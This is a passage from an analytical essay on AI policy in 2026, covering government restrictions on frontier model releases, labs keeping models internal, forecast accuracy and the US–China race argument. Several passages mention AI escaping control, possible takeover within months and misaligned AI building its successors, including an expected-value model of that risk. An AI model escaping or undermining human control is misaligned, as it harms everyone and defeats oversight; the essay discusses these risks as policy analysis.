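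Civilian buyers spread a technology, but governments can also restrict the civilian companies that supply it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order ended public access. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that government pressure had led it to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

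These cases show that a government can stop a deployed AI model within days, but they offer little evidence about lasting restraint. Anthropic's models were back on 1 July, less than three weeks later. The motive is also in dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration acted less out of fear of the model than to hurt Anthropic, with which it had been feuding. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but did not publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Outside forecasters therefore have to guess which rules will apply to the next release.

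The laboratories also hold models back. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt the unreleased models can be released safely. Some people at the companies want to keep future models for internal use, and others want training to stop. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even when that costs it money.

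But a company that keeps a model internal is still using it. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents. So the claim that companies will build and use the strongest AI has held so far, but the claim that they will promptly sell it has not. Unlike the gas that armies kept in store during the Second World War, the unreleased models have been used.

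### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have more often been too cautious than too bold. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to eighteen.

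| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast, bolder than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
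| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on total output and employment | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The first two rows are about capability, the next two about adoption and the last about effects. The capability forecasts were the furthest off. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close more than three years early. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Claude helped to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The adoption forecasts were also too low, but by much less, and the forecast of small economic effects was right.

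A public tally of bold predictions shows a similar split. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true, and the other four failed. Only one of those four was about capability, the prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The other three were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code and join the workforce as agents. The tally covers the most prominent predictions, so these five can't give a reliable success rate.

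The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shows how quickly good forecasters can change their minds. The group moved its dates later during 2025, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that by April 2026, faster progress in coding had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028.

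That November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shortened their forecasts again (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel has also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *I was seriously wrong* (November 2026).

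These forecasts are much better made than most claims about weapons, because they give dates and probabilities. The AI Futures Project's forecast is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development substantially. Quoting it without that condition turns it into a claim of inevitability that the project did not make.

Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an older survey of AI experts and found six milestones that came later than expected and six that came earlier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found one clear underestimate among forecasts for 2025, a median forecast that was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Some of those forecasters underestimated the models and also wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might suggest dangerous abilities.

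For the headquarters example, the recent errors are a reason to raise the chance that someone builds the system and to bring its deadline forward. But raising that chance from 95% to 99% lifts the final figure only from 8.0% to 8.3%. Faster progress changes the forecast much more if it also makes armies more likely to buy the system or makes it more decisive. Evidence about purchases and organisational change can settle whether it does either, but test scores can't. So far, that evidence shows adoption running only somewhat ahead of forecasts.

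### The race for advanced AI

The race argument has been important in American AI policy since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Within hours he cancelled an order that required leading AI companies to share safety test results with the government. According to Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, he reasoned that the rule threatened to slow innovation and give up the American lead over China. By June 2026 the same administration was restricting American companies. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, made a similar argument against those limits, warning that they could hand Chinese companies a victory in developing and selling rival models.

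Critics say that racing is dangerous for the winner too. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to ensure that an AI capable of replacing their researchers would share human aims, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be disastrous. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also called for a pause and warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz adds that there are many sceptics.

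The two sides partly disagree about which outcomes to include. Suppose a government values winning the race at +100, losing it at −100, an AI that escapes everyone's control at −1,000, and a halt by both sides at 0. It has an even chance of winning, and there is a 10% risk that such an AI escapes.

- Racing is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −100.
- Halting alone, while the rival continues at the same risk, is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −190.

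With these numbers, halting alone is worse than racing, as in the race argument, but a halt by both sides is better than either. If racing raises the risk of losing control to 30%, and a rival without competition would run only a 10% risk, racing is worth −300, which is worse than halting alone, still worth −190. So even if the rival is certain to continue, whether to race depends on how much racing adds to the danger.

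The hydrogen bomb offers evidence for both sides. Sakharov's view that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin supports the defenders, but York thought that the United States would have lost little by coming second. York's reasoning applies less well to AI if a lead can grow. A company moving at 1.7 times the normal pace gains more than eight months a year on a rival moving at the normal pace. But rivals can also use AI to speed up their own research, and they can copy the leader. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the weights. If so, the leader's research would also help its rival.

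The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949 relied on other countries detecting a test. Training an AI model produces no fallout, so an agreement to halt would need some other way to detect cheating. According to Clark (2026, *Import AI 473*), the American research institute RAND recommends that the United States develop technology to verify possible agreements and ways to see who has large amounts of computing power. RAND does not say that the country should sign such an agreement, but wants to keep the option open because nobody knows which strategy is best.

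The gas case shows that enemies who distrust each other can refrain from using a weapon through a long war, partly out of fear for their own side. A government that thought an uncontrolled AI would harm its own people first would have a similar reason to hold back. But Churchill's planners also expected little benefit from gas, while governments and companies expect a great deal from AI. The ban covered only use, and both sides went on developing gas. The case therefore supports a clear rule against a particular use of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, more than it supports a halt to building more capable systems.
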